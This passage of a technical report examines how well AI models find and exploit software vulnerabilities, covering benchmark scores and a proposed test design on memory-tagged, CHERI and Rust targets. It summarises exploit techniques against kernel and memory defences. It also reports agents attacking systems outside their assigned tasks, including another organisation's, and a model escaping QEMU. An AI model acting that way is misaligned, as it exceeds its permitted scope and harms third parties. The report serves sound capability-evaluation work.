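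A simple formula shows why the mix says so little about skill. Let *N* be the number of bugs of one class in the code the model searched, *f* the fraction it found, and *c* the fraction of those that people confirmed and published. The ratio of published memory bugs (M) to other bugs (L) is then

(*N*_M / *N*_L) × (*f*_M / *f*_L) × (*c*_M / *c*_L)

In Anthropic's list this ratio is 64 to 27, or about 2.4. A model equally good at finding both kinds of bug would produce the same ratio if the code contained twice as many memory bugs as other bugs and a memory bug, once found, was 1.2 times as likely to be confirmed and published. The factors of 2 and 1.2 are invented, and nobody has published the real values.

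The 91 findings are also less than 2% of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had disclosed to developers by then. The rest could have quite a different mix of bug types.

### Securin's comparison

Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, looked beyond a single AI developer. The post, for the security company Securin, compares 186 CVEs publicly credited to AI with 1,654 "weaponised" CVEs from 2026, meaning those with a public exploit, and with all 40,323 CVEs published in 2026 up to that point. It gives two different sets of percentages without explaining why:

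| Type of weakness | Found by AI | Weaponised | All 2026 CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, in the summary | 50.1% | 9.8% | 18.4% |
| Memory corruption, in the main text | 57.7% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| Injection, in the summary | 4.2% | 31.0% | 23.0% |
| Injection, in the main text | 3.8% | 24.3% | 20.1% |

The number of AI-found CVEs also changes from 186 to 185. These discrepancies don't affect the broad pattern, because in either version memory corruption is 2.7 to 3.1 times as common among the AI-found CVEs as in the full 2026 set.

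Verma concludes that AI is not just finding the same bugs as humans but faster. That fairly describes the published bugs, but the comparison can't show that models are worse at finding the bugs they report less often, because the 40,323 CVEs include many bugs in web applications and plug-ins, whereas AI developers have put much of their effort into well-known C programs. Securin also sells help with prioritizing vulnerabilities, and the post's main advice is that customers should not use a bug's class as a reason to give AI-found bugs a low priority.

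The 186 CVEs are probably a small part of what AI had found by then. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) counts 2,290 records from January to October 2026 that name an AI system as the finder. These made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of all records each quarter. At that rate, Securin's 40,323 CVEs would include roughly 970 to 1,130 found by AI, five or six times as many as Securin used. The two counts may define an AI discovery differently, but a sample that leaves out most cases can easily over-represent the companies that publicise their finds best.

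The same study makes a better comparison between AI-found vulnerabilities and others recorded by the same organisations, which removes some of the differences between kinds of software. In this comparison, AI-found vulnerabilities were about as likely as the others to be rated high or critical.

Securin's figures also provide little information about logic bugs specifically. Injection is the only other class for which Verma gives percentages, and it is in some ways closer to memory corruption, as Carlini and colleagues say. Yang and colleagues separate injection from flaws that break an application's own rules. A tester can often confirm an injection bug by checking whether a harmless command ran, without knowing anything about the application's permissions.

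### Exploits that need no memory corruption

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out according to their code. An attacker typically steals from one by calling its functions in ways its programmers didn't foresee, without corrupting any memory. Theft is also easy to verify, because a tester can run the attack on a simulated blockchain and see how much money the attacker ends up with.

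Xiao, Killian and colleagues used this idea to build SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together developed exploits worth $4.6 million for contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 12 cases reported after 1 January 2026. Each model had eight tries per contract to find a flaw and write the exploit.

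In the May 2026 results, Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated revenue, about 75% more than the next-best model, and was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. It also led most of the memory-corruption results in ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so its advantage in writing exploits extends beyond memory bugs.

The revenue figure is hard to interpret as a measure of skill because it weights contracts by how much money they hold, not by how hard they are to exploit. Cheng and colleagues say that much of the gap came from Mythos Preview exploiting contracts that other models could not. A score of 12 out of 12 also leaves no room for a better model to score higher. There is no sensible way to convert dollars into V8 bugs, so these results can't show whether Mythos Preview is better at logic bugs or memory corruption.

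SCONE-bench suggests that the difficulty of checking logic bugs hinders testers more than attackers. A tester who wants to count every logic bug in a program needs to know all of the program's rules, while an attacker who wants money or somebody else's messages only has to notice when they have them. Models may therefore be more dangerous with logic bugs than their scores in open-ended searches suggest, if the attacker's goal is easy to recognise.

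### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two Linux kernel flaws from 2026 show how blurred the line between logic bugs and memory corruption can be. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes the first as a logic bug in the kernel's cryptography code. An ordinary user could take full control of the machine by changing the kernel's in-memory copy of a file that they had permission only to read. The file on disk stayed the same.

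The flaw came from three changes to the kernel between 2011 and 2017, each reasonable on its own. One cryptographic routine used the space just past the end of its output for temporary data. After the last change, that space could contain pages from a read-only file. The CVE record in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431 (GCVE-0-2026-31431)* lists the flaw under improper transfer of a resource and inconsistent input, not a memory-corruption class.

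A strict reader could still call Copy Fail memory corruption, since the kernel writes where it should not. But the kernel itself had added the file's pages to the list of places the routine could write to, so a check on each pointer might not catch the bug, much as tagging did not catch the Mali driver bugs. For a forecast about MTE or CHERI, whether they would catch Copy Fail matters more than whether it counts as memory corruption, and no one appears to have tested that.

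AI helped find Copy Fail, but a person supplied the central idea. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, suspected that the kernel's cryptography code might mishandle pages from read-only files. He gave this hint to Xint Code, the company's AI tool, which scanned that part of the kernel and reported the flaw after about an hour. Without a scan that omitted the hint, we can't tell how much the tool contributed.

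Dirty Frag combines two flaws of the same family. The abstract reproduced in codeKK's *dirtyfrag* calls it a deterministic logic bug, which doesn't depend on lucky timing, and credits Hyunwoo Kim with finding it. There is no good evidence that AI found it. An unsigned blog post, *Dirty Frag*, says Kim found it by auditing the code manually, but Kim doesn't appear to have said whether he used AI. Dirty Frag therefore shouldn't count as an AI discovery, though Copy Fail should count as a joint human-AI discovery.

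### Testing the same models on both classes

*HoF-Bench* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison because it includes both logic bugs and memory corruption. It tests whether models below the frontier can rediscover 95 vulnerabilities in eight projects. Four are written in C, including OpenSSL and curl, and four are web applications in PHP or JavaScript.

Most of the memory errors are in the C projects, though, and most of the access-control failures are in the web applications, so a difference in scores could come from the language rather than the class of bug. Experts have also examined OpenSSL and curl for decades, which would make the remaining bugs of any class harder to find. An AI system from the company AISLE originally found all 95 bugs, so the benchmark contains none that the system could not find.

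Armillotta and colleagues tested only logic flaws in C and C++ programs, which kept the language constant but left no memory bugs for comparison. Their system, which first picks out relevant functions and summarises the project's security rules, found 20 of 35 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 and 14 with GPT-5.4. Agents that explored the code freely did substantially worse, including one that used the newer Claude Opus 4.8, so the score evidently depends a lot on the software around the model.

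Yang and colleagues' 132 flaws are all logic bugs too, mostly in web applications. Each model tried to exploit each flaw once with the source code and once without it, with limits of 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. In the October 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 23% of its attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, GPT-5.4 in 18% and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 in 17%. The models failed most often because they didn't identify who should be forbidden to do what, which accounted for 59% of Opus 4.8's failures.

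Nobody has run the same models on memory bugs under the same limits, so these low scores don't show that logic bugs are especially hard for models. The researchers had also disguised the programs so that models couldn't recall known vulnerabilities. When they restored the real names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. Memory-bug benchmarks that leave names visible could therefore look easier even if memory bugs are no easier for models.

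The newest models are even harder to judge. Yang and colleagues gave ten unsolved flaws to a larger group of models, allowing an hour and $50 per attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding in four of its 20 attempts. OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra, so the test did not measure that model's ability.

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports tests of Mythos Preview by XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. On web applications, the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both had the source code. On Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, it found more real bugs with fewer false positives than earlier models. XBOW didn't score web applications and Chromium on a common scale. The company found that the model was better at spotting possible bugs than at confirming that an attack worked. Epoch AI,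 a research group, sees a clear jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit bugs, but is unsure how much better it is than earlier models at finding them.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no controlled comparison of logic bugs and memory corruption on a frontier model. The best-supported difference is that memory errors are clearly easier to confirm. Models can find and exploit bugs of both classes, but the evidence is too uneven to show which class they handle better.

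A ranking would also need a human baseline. Suppose that a model finds 60% of the memory bugs in a program and 30% of the logic bugs, while experts with the same amount of time find 40% and 10%. The model finds a higher share of the memory bugs, but its advantage over the experts is larger on logic bugs, where it finds three times as many as they do, compared with 1.5 times as many memory bugs. An assessor needs the model's absolute rate on logic bugs to judge what it could do to a protected system, and the comparison with people to judge how much AI changes the threat.

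A library like wolfSSL would be a good place to measure performance on both logic bugs and memory corruption, because its codebase contains both. Testers could hide the project's name, choose known bugs of each class that had survived for similar lengths of time, and give models and human experts the same budget. They would have to write a separate oracle for each logic bug, but AddressSanitizer would do most of the checking for the memory bugs.

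## What current AI exploit benchmarks run on

ExploitBench, ExploitGym and KEX-bench (from *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*) test whether AI models can turn known memory bugs into exploits, and all three run on x86 processors. Memory tagging and pointer authentication are Arm features, so no target in these benchmarks has either. None of the benchmarks uses CHERI hardware or sets tasks in Rust. In September 2026, a model got a perfect score on ExploitBench without facing any of these defences.

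### Targets, defences and success checks

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | KEX-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 41 bugs in V8 | 520 bugs in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel | 25 Linux and 20 Windows kernel tasks |
| Processor | x86-64 | x86 | x86-64 |
| Language | C++ | C and C++ | C on Linux; compiled drivers without source code on Windows |
| Defences | Always on: ASLR, stack canaries, V8 sandbox | Off in the main runs, on in re-runs: ASLR, stack canaries, V8 sandbox, KASLR, limits on unprivileged processes | KASLR on Linux; no comparison with defences on and off |
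| What the model gets | Description and patch | Description and an input that triggers the bug | Description and patch, sometimes with an input that triggers the bug |
| Success check | 16 automatic flags | A secret value, then an AI judge | An automatic check for one primitive |

Wang and colleagues describe ExploitGym's ordinary programs as "primarily" C and C++ projects and mention no Rust target. They list Windows, iOS and Android among the systems they don't cover, and phones are where most people would encounter memory tagging or PAC. KEX-bench also leaves stronger mitigations out of scope.

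The success checks also affect which skills count. To pass ExploitBench's code-execution check, an exploit must give the engine's main thread a random name, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. Lee and Brumley designed this check to accept only exploits that run the attacker's own instructions or chain together existing ones. A data-only attack, like Calif's on the M5 Mac, would get no credit at this level, however damaging. ExploitGym's kernel tasks accept more kinds of attack, because any route to real kernel privileges can reach the secret.

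ExploitGym's AI judge then decides whether the agent used the assigned bug. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but only 157 and 120 of these counted as successes. In most of the others, the agent found a different bug nearby that was easier to exploit. A real attacker wouldn't care which bug worked, so the number of secrets retrieved is arguably the better measure of danger. The two models are almost level on that measure.

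The judges are fairly reliable. A GPT-5.5 judge matched human reviewers in all 58 cases compared, and a Claude Opus 4.6 judge matched them in 56. In the other two, the Claude judge wrongly accepted exploits of unrelated bugs. The Claude judge was the only one used for Mythos Preview's runs, so the count of 157 may be slightly too high.

An agent can also attack systems around the test instead of its assigned target. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), agents running ExploitGym compromised another organisation's systems. OpenAI then built a simulated version of the benchmark with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to access them in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

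KEX-bench checks for one exact effect, such as writing a random value to a kernel address that the test has just chosen, and gives no credit for crashing the kernel. All the Windows tasks require this kind of write, because an ordinary Windows program can look up the kernel addresses it needs, and a write primitive is then enough to gain full privileges.

### The May 2026 baseline

Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview reached code execution on 21 of ExploitBench's 41 bugs. This figure combines two versions of the test. The model succeeded on 18 bugs when it worked without interruption, and on 16 when the test software prompted it to continue if it stopped early and to wrap up near the end. It therefore exploited 13 bugs in both versions, five only without prompting and three only with it. Each version allowed three runs per bug, so the total counts every bug the model exploited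 in at least one of six runs.

GPT-5.5 was the only other model to reach code execution, and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. It did so on one bug in Lee and Brumley's paper and two on the public leaderboard. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley works, says GPT-5.5 bypassed the V8 sandbox about half the time. The paper's results contradict this, because GPT-5.5 built primitives outside the sandbox on at most two bugs in any version of the test. Bugcrowd may have meant the 20 to 22 bugs on which GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox with prompting or OpenAI's tool.

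On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13.4%). Each model had one two-hour attempt per task. Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks when the researchers extended the limit to six hours, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on KEX-bench, solving 14 of the 25 Linux tasks and one of the 20 Windows tasks. When given an input that triggered the bug, it solved 23 Linux tasks and eight Windows tasks. Crashing the kernel was often easier than building the required primitive. Without a supplied input, GPT-5.4 caused a crash or a memory-error report in 17 Linux tasks but built the primitive in only five. The paper doesn't test Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which both did far better than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on ExploitGym, so KEX-bench's scores are weak evidence of what current frontier models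 can do.

### Scores in September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares several newer models. The OpenAI models ran without their usual safeguards. The last column covers 20 serious V8 bugs from June to August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Newer V8 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 30.4% | Not given |
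| Claude Mythos 5 | Not given | 28.4% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | Not given |

These scores predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so they may well understate what the strongest public models can do now. OpenAI's table labels the Mythos results as Fable, which is the same model with more safeguards. The ranking matches Anthropic's report that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both benchmarks. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model with no specific training for cyber tasks.

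The ExploitBench percentages are harder to compare with the May results. Epoch AI reports the average share of the 16 flags a model earns, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses the same measure. A perfect score means code execution on all 41 bugs either way, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% can't be converted into a number of bugs. On ExploitGym, OpenAI removed the time limit for its own models, while Mythos Preview had only two hours in May. OpenAI says removing the limit made little difference because its models work quickly.

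OpenAI built the newer V8 test because it worried that its models had seen the older bugs in training. GPT-6 Astra's drop from 100% to 39% is consistent with that worry but has other possible explanations. According to Cheng and colleagues, the original 41 bugs came from a public list of V8 exploits, so attackers had probably shown that many of them were exploitable. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 newer bugs may not allow code execution. The newer test also counts only code execution, so a model gets no credit for the earlier steps.

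GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% partly because it was limited to 300 turns. With looser limits, it scored 11.5%. GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days during the test.

In separate expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra used previously unknown bugs to break out of a hardened browser and to gain full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI doesn't name either product or describe the hardware. These results show that the model can defeat strong conventional defences, but not whether it can defeat memory tagging or PAC.

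### Tedium and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken defences that make attacks tedious more than it would weaken hard barriers, and they counted KASLR as a hard barrier. ExploitGym re-ran each solved task with the defences switched on, which partly tests this prediction.

| Target | Defences switched on | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
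| Ordinary programs | ASLR, stack canaries | 25 of 107 (23%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | 37 of 246 (15%) |
| V8 | ASLR, V8 sandbox | 17 of 38 (45%) | 3 of 27 (11%) | 20 of 87 (23%) |
| Linux kernel | KASLR, limits on unprivileged processes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 8 of 22 (36%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |

Across all the models, the kernel row has the highest success rate, which suggests that KASLR is not an unusually hard barrier. However, the row has only 12 successes, and some are probably different models solving the same task. Stronger models also kept a larger share of their successes, from 29% for Mythos Preview down to none for Claude Opus 4.6. So better models are making progress against the defences that Carlini and colleagues expected to hold.

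This doesn't refute the prediction, because the experiment includes no defence that works mainly through tedium to compare with the hard barriers. The results also combine two defences for each type of target. A kernel exploit may have failed because of KASLR, or because unprivileged processes had lost access to the part of the kernel containing the bug.

Some of the drop may have nothing to do with the defences. A model that solves a task once may fail it the next time under identical conditions, and Wang and colleagues report no second run with the defences off. KEX-bench gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In five identical runs of 25 Linux tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 10, 10, 8, 10 and 13, for a total of 51 successes spread over 21 different tasks. If it solved task *i* in *k*_i of the five runs, the average chance that a success was repeated in another run is

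Σ *k*_i(*k*_i − 1) / (4 × 51)

The paper doesn't give each *k*_i, but the totals limit this value to between 38% and 72%, so a model re-run with no new defences would lose between a quarter and three-fifths of its successes. ExploitGym uses other tasks and models, so we can't use this calculation to correct its figures, but the defences are probably somewhat weaker than the raw drop suggests.

To get past KASLR, the agents changed text settings that the kernel keeps in writable memory, or used side channels that leaked addresses. Against ordinary ASLR, they sometimes overwrote only part of a pointer, which left the unknown part intact, so they had to guess only a few bits.

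KASLR is a hard barrier only for an attacker who needs an unknown kernel address and has no way to learn it. If just a few bits are unknown and a wrong guess has no consequences, KASLR only makes the attack tedious. Whether a defence is a hard barrier therefore depends on the bug, the rest of the system and the consequences of a failed attempt, as well as on the defence itself.

The benchmarks differ in how they treat unreliable exploits. ExploitGym's agents can reset a target and try again. ExploitBench runs each submission in three rounds with different memory layouts and gives credit only if it succeeds in all three. An exploit with a one-in-16 chance of working, the odds of guessing a random memory tag, would need about 16 attempts on average under ExploitGym's rules. Under ExploitBench's rules, it would pass about once in 4,096 submissions, so a model that submitted it on each of its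 300 turns would have only about a 7% chance of getting credit.

Under these rules, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with hardcoded addresses, and none earned credit for a primitive through those addresses. An assessor who added memory tagging to both benchmarks could get very different results for the same model just because the benchmarks treat retries differently.

CHERI's bounds checks are closer to a hard barrier because they don't depend on chance or secrets. But an attacker can still look for a bug that CHERI doesn't cover, and neither benchmark can measure how often a model would find one.

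### The 16 flags on protected hardware

No one appears to have run ExploitBench with memory tagging or on CHERI, so the table is a judgement based on how the defences work. It assumes that every object in V8's heap has its own tag or bounds.

| ExploitBench flags | With memory tagging | With CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the patched function; reaching the patched lines | Keep their meaning | Keep their meaning |
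| AddressSanitizer report | Keeps its meaning | Keeps its meaning, if run on a conventional build |
| Crash; different exit from the patched version | A model can earn them when the defence stops the attack | Same, and the crash check must recognise CHERI faults |
| Finding an object's address | Useful only with the matching tag | Loses most of its value |
| Making the engine treat a number as an object | Also needs the right tag | Impossible as defined |
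| Reading inside the sandbox; writing inside the sandbox | Also need the right tags | Limited to the bounds of pointers the attacker can use |
| Leaking an address in the program, the C library or the stack (three flags) | Keep their meaning | Lose most of their value |
| Reading any address; writing any address | Also need the right tags | Impossible without a pointer that covers the address |
| Redirecting the processor to a chosen address | Keeps its meaning | Impossible without a genuine pointer to code there |
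| Running the attacker's own code | Keeps its meaning | Keeps its meaning |

Eight of the 16 flags keep their meaning with memory tagging, and four do with CHERI. The crash flag's meaning changes the most. On a conventional machine, a crash suggests that the attacker has begun to corrupt memory, but on a protected one it may mean that the processor stopped the attack before it corrupted anything.

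Some of the checks would also give wrong results if moved unchanged to new hardware. For example, ExploitBench's check for a general read primitive creates a new page and gives the exploit its address as a number. On a system with memory tagging, a new page normally has no protective tags, so a model could earn the flag without bypassing tagging. On CHERI, the number alone doesn't give access to the page, so a model with a real but narrower primitive would fail. None of the 16 flags covers leaking a memory tag or substituting one genuine CHERI pointer for another, which are among the skills that would matter most.

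The assumption about V8's heap is generous. The engine manages its own memory, so it would have to set the tags or bounds itself, and Google's V8 team has said it doesn't plan to use MTE in the process that displays web pages. ExploitBench might therefore measure nearly the same skills as it does now if it were run unchanged on a phone with tagging.

### The case for today's targets

Testing on conventional machines is still worthwhile. V8 is part of Chrome, Edge and Node.js and runs on billions of devices, so an exploit for it is valuable to attackers. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 bug against a version in use, even if the bug is already public. The Linux and Windows kernels are just as widespread. A model that scores well on these targets is capable of dangerous attacks today, even if its exploits would fail on a CHERI board.

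Conventional targets are also much easier to reproduce. Lee and Brumley fixed the version of every software component, so anyone who rebuilds a target years later should get the same one. A tester can run many copies at once on rented servers, and Lee and Brumley say a full set of runs takes a few hours if the AI company allows enough simultaneous requests. Phones and prototype CHERI boards are harder to obtain in large numbers and to reset after a crash. Even KEX-bench is less convenient to reproduce, because its developers can't legally distribute the Windows images.

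A fixed set of bugs makes progress visible only until a model reaches the maximum score, which weakens the argument for keeping the same bugs for comparability over time. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is striking because those bugs had mostly defeated public models in May, but the score can't rise any further. Epoch AI notes that scores on older cyber benchmarks were already so close to the maximum that they hid much of Mythos Preview's advantage over GPT-5.5. It welcomed ExploitBench as a test with room for higher scores, but that room lasted less than four months.

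Scores are comparable only if the conditions also stay the same. On KEX-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 31 of 70 tasks with one coding tool and 20 with another, under the same instructions and limits. With prompting during the test, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the sandbox on 22 V8 bugs, up from 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. An assessor who keeps the old targets as a baseline also needs to keep the old tools and limits, or rerun the older models with the new tools and limits.

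## Building test targets on protected platforms

A benchmark for protected hardware needs to stop rewarding skills that no longer help an attacker and test the skills that replace them. The table shows how each defence changes the value of each skill. "Removed" means the skill no longer helps the attacker. The Rust column assumes the vulnerable component is written in Rust and runs on conventional hardware.

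| Sub-capability | PAC | Memory tagging | CHERI | Rust | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering a memory bug | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Harder | Firecracker, where a guest had to change a queue at the wrong time |
| Triage | More valuable | More valuable | More valuable | More valuable | Calif's two Mac bugs, of kinds that tags don't catch |
| Building a primitive from an overflow | Unchanged | Harder | Removed, except inside one object | Removed in safe code | Nginx, where the planted overflows faulted |
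| Building a primitive from a stale pointer | Unchanged | Harder | Harder | Removed in safe code | TikTag, which needed the right tag first |
| Leaking an address | Unchanged | More valuable, since a leaked pointer includes its tag | Mostly removed | Unchanged | Nginx's heap leak, which CheriBSD blocked |
| Learning a secret through timing | More valuable | More valuable | Unchanged | Unchanged | PACMAN and TikTag |
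| Hijacking control flow | Harder | Unchanged after a successful write | Harder | Unchanged after an unsafe write | Coruna, which needed separate PAC bypasses |
| Rearranging genuine pointers | More valuable | Unchanged | More valuable | Unchanged | JavaScriptCore on CheriBSD |
| Changing data without a hijack | More valuable | Harder, except inside one object | Harder, except inside one object | Unchanged after an unsafe write | Calif's data-only attack on the M5 Mac |
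| Turning control into the goal | Unchanged | Unchanged | Harder with compartments | Unchanged | CheriBSD's library compartments, which leaked through the linker |
| Finding logic bugs | More valuable | More valuable | More valuable | More valuable | The Mali driver bug and gitoxide |

These ratings are judgements, and most rest on one or two cases. Triage also changes. On a conventional machine, the attacker mainly wants to know how much control a bug gives. Under tagging or CHERI, they also need to know whether the hardware will detect the bad access, and in Rust, whether a crash is memory corruption or a controlled panic.

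As of early December 2026, no published AI benchmark appears to cover any of these platforms. The closest thing is an attempt in which Suiche's AI agent spent five days trying to take over an M5 Mac using a published bug, and failed. This was a single attempt on one bug, and nobody ran the same agent on a Mac without tagging, so we can't tell how much MIE contributed to the failure.

### One program, five builds

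A better test would keep the program and its bugs the same and change only the protection. Nginx is a good candidate because it already has a CHERI port. The contest's bugs and the inputs that trigger them are public, so a tester should plant new ones, for example 24 memory bugs and eight logic bugs such as missing permission checks. The memory bugs should include type confusions and uninitialised reads, which the contest left out. If the memory bugs are all in one module and the logic bugs are elsewhere, only that module needs a Rust version, and the logic bugs stay the same throughout.

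The tester then makes five builds, all for Arm processors:

- ordinary C on Linux
- the same C on the same Linux machine, with synchronous tagging
- the Linux version with the vulnerable module in Rust
- ordinary C on CheriBSD, on a Morello board
- the same C compiled for CHERI, on the same board

The CHERI build needs its own baseline, an ordinary build on the same operating system. When roundofthree ported Nginx, the CHERI version of Linux didn't yet protect programs against stale heap pointers, so they used CheriBSD. Comparing a CHERI build on CheriBSD with an ordinary build on Linux would mix the effects of CHERI with those of a less familiar operating system. CheriBSD can run ordinary Arm programs alongside CHERI ones, so both builds can run on the same kernel.

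| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Ordinary and tagged C, both on Linux | The effect of tagging |
| Ordinary and CHERI C, both on CheriBSD | The effect of bounds and revocation together |
| The same CHERI build with revocation on and off | The effect of revocation alone |
| Ordinary C on Linux and on CheriBSD | How much the different system and machine affect the model |
| Ordinary C and part-Rust, both on Linux | The effect of Rust and of every other change in the rewrite |
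| Logic bugs in any of these pairs | Whether something other than memory protection changed |

Nginx's own allocator needs changes in both protected builds. For CHERI, Roundofthree had to add bounds to each piece of memory the allocator hands out, and a tagged build would need to give each piece its own tag. The baselines should use the same modified allocator with the protection switched off, so that a change in memory layout isn't mistaken for an effect of tagging or CHERI.

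In an invented example, a model exploits 12 of the 24 memory bugs in the ordinary Linux build and four in the tagged one. It exploits three of these bugs in both builds, nine only without tags and one only with them. If tagging made no difference, each of the ten bugs exploited in only one build would be equally likely to be exploited in either, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would happen about 2% of the time. The drop is therefore probably not due to chance. If the model also exploits five of the eight logic bugs in both builds, that is some evidence that the tagged build isn't simply harder to work with. A fall from five to one would suggest a problem with the build or the tools.

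ExploitGym re-ran only the tasks that a model had already solved, so it would have missed the one bug that worked only with tags. Testers should run every bug on every build several times, including the bugs that the model failed on the baseline. Running 32 bugs on five builds five times each would take 800 runs. Lee and Brumley report an average cost of $204 per ExploitBench run for Mythos Preview, so 800 runs would cost about $163,000. With GPT-5.5, at $51 a run, they would cost about $41,000.

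These runs would give the model one bug at a time, which is the right way to measure a defence, but real attackers can choose which bug to use. A tester could add a version in which all 32 bugs are present and the model may use any of them. If CHERI sharply lowered the model's score on assigned bugs but hardly changed it when the model could choose, CHERI would have redirected the model to other bugs without stopping it.

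### Recompiling and rewriting

Even recompiling a program can change its bugs. On CHERI, for example, Nginx must always allocate a new array when a full one grows, because the old pointer's bounds can't expand. This changes what is next to the array in memory. The operating system matters too. One of the contest's added features crashed on FreeBSD when it tried to close a file it had never opened, which doesn't cause a crash on recent versions of Linux.

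The tester therefore has to check that each bug is still reachable in each build, which can rule out many candidates. Wang and colleagues started with 403 possible V8 tasks for ExploitGym and kept only 185 after building the vulnerable versions and confirming that the supplied inputs triggered the bugs.

A Rust rewrite is a much less clean comparison, because the result depends on the programmer as well as the language. The programmer has to decide what happens to each planted bug. Safe Rust would reject some of these bugs at compile time and turn others into panics. The programmer might also fix a bug without noticing, or introduce a new one, as happened in Android's Binder driver.

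Two Rust versions of the module would help to distinguish preventing a bug from making it harder to exploit. Programmers who have never seen the bug list could write the first from a description of what the module should do, which would show how many of the mistakes remain after a normal rewrite. In the second, the tester could recreate some of the bugs by breaking an assumption that an unsafe block relies on, which would show whether a model can find and exploit memory bugs that exist in Rust. Averaging the two scores would hide this distinction.

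Recompiling is also more realistic than rewriting for most old software. Malenko (2026), in slides that favour CHERI, estimates that trillions of lines of C and C++ code would need rewriting. Malenko acknowledges that CHERI needs new hardware, which is also an obstacle for testers.

### Phones, boards and emulators

| Protection | Real hardware | Emulation | What emulation misses |
|---|---|---|---|
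| Memory tagging | Pixel phones, Ampere servers | QEMU | Timing leaks and realistic asynchronous checks |
| MIE | M5 Macs, iPhone 17 and later | QEMU covers only the processor's tagging feature | Apple's allocators and its protection of the tags |
| CHERI on large processors | Morello boards | CHERI developers' version of QEMU, Arm's Morello model | Timing leaks of secret data |
| CHERI on microcontrollers | CHERIoT chips | CHERIoT simulators | Chip-specific timing |

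Phones and Macs are easy to buy but awkward to automate. A tester can still compare an app with and without tagging on a single device, because Android and Apple both let developers turn tagging on for their own apps. Testing Apple's kernel is harder. An M4 Mac and an M5 Mac running the same version of macOS would make a reasonable pair, since only the M5 has MIE, but the chips also differ in other ways.

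Morello was a research prototype, so boards are scarce. CHERIoT, a CHERI design for small embedded devices, has its own operating system and isn't suitable for a server like Nginx, so it would need a separate target, such as the firmware of a network sensor. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, reports that most CHERI development has now moved to RISC-V, an open processor design. Results from Morello may therefore not carry over exactly to the first commercial CHERI products.

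QEMU, the virtual machine monitor that Claude escaped from, can also emulate an Arm processor. Documentation by Maydell, a QEMU maintainer, describes a switch for memory tagging that is off by default, so a tester can run the same virtual machine with tagging on and off. The feature request *Implement FEAT_MTE4* notes that QEMU has supported an earlier form of tagging since version 6.1 and that Apple's MIE uses an enhanced form. *Closing the Hardware Gap* (Bennée, 2026) lists the enhanced form among the additions in version 11.1, released on 11 August (QEMU, 2026).

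The choice of emulated processor can spoil a comparison. According to QEMU's documentation, a named processor has only the features of the real chip, while "max" has everything that QEMU can emulate. A tester who switches from a named processor to "max" to get memory tagging would also change many other features.

QEMU can also run a virtual machine directly on a real processor, through KVM, which is much faster than emulation. ExploitGym already does this on x86, where each connection to a kernel task gets its own virtual machine. Doing the same with memory tagging would need an Arm server that supports tagging. When QEMU's developers added support for tagging under KVM, described in *arm/kvm*, they disabled migration to another host because they had no way to move the tags with the memory. Snapshots use much of the same code as migration, so a tester might have to restart each target from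 scratch after a crash.

### Why an emulator can't test TikTag

TikTag depends on the traces that speculative execution leaves in a real processor's cache. An emulator like QEMU reproduces the correct result of each instruction but not the speculative work that a particular chip starts and then discards, so the attacker has no traces to measure.

QEMU's *Cache Modelling TCG Plugin* (2021) explains that QEMU's cache add-on simulates an ideal cache with a few simple settings, because QEMU is "not a microarchitectural emulator", meaning that it doesn't copy a chip's internal workings. An AI model that found a working way to leak tags on a Pixel 8 would get nothing from it in QEMU, even with the add-on, and its score would be too low. Arm's free software models have the same limitation. KVM uses a real processor's speculation, but a leak on an Ampere server isn't evidence of one on a Pixel, or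 the reverse.

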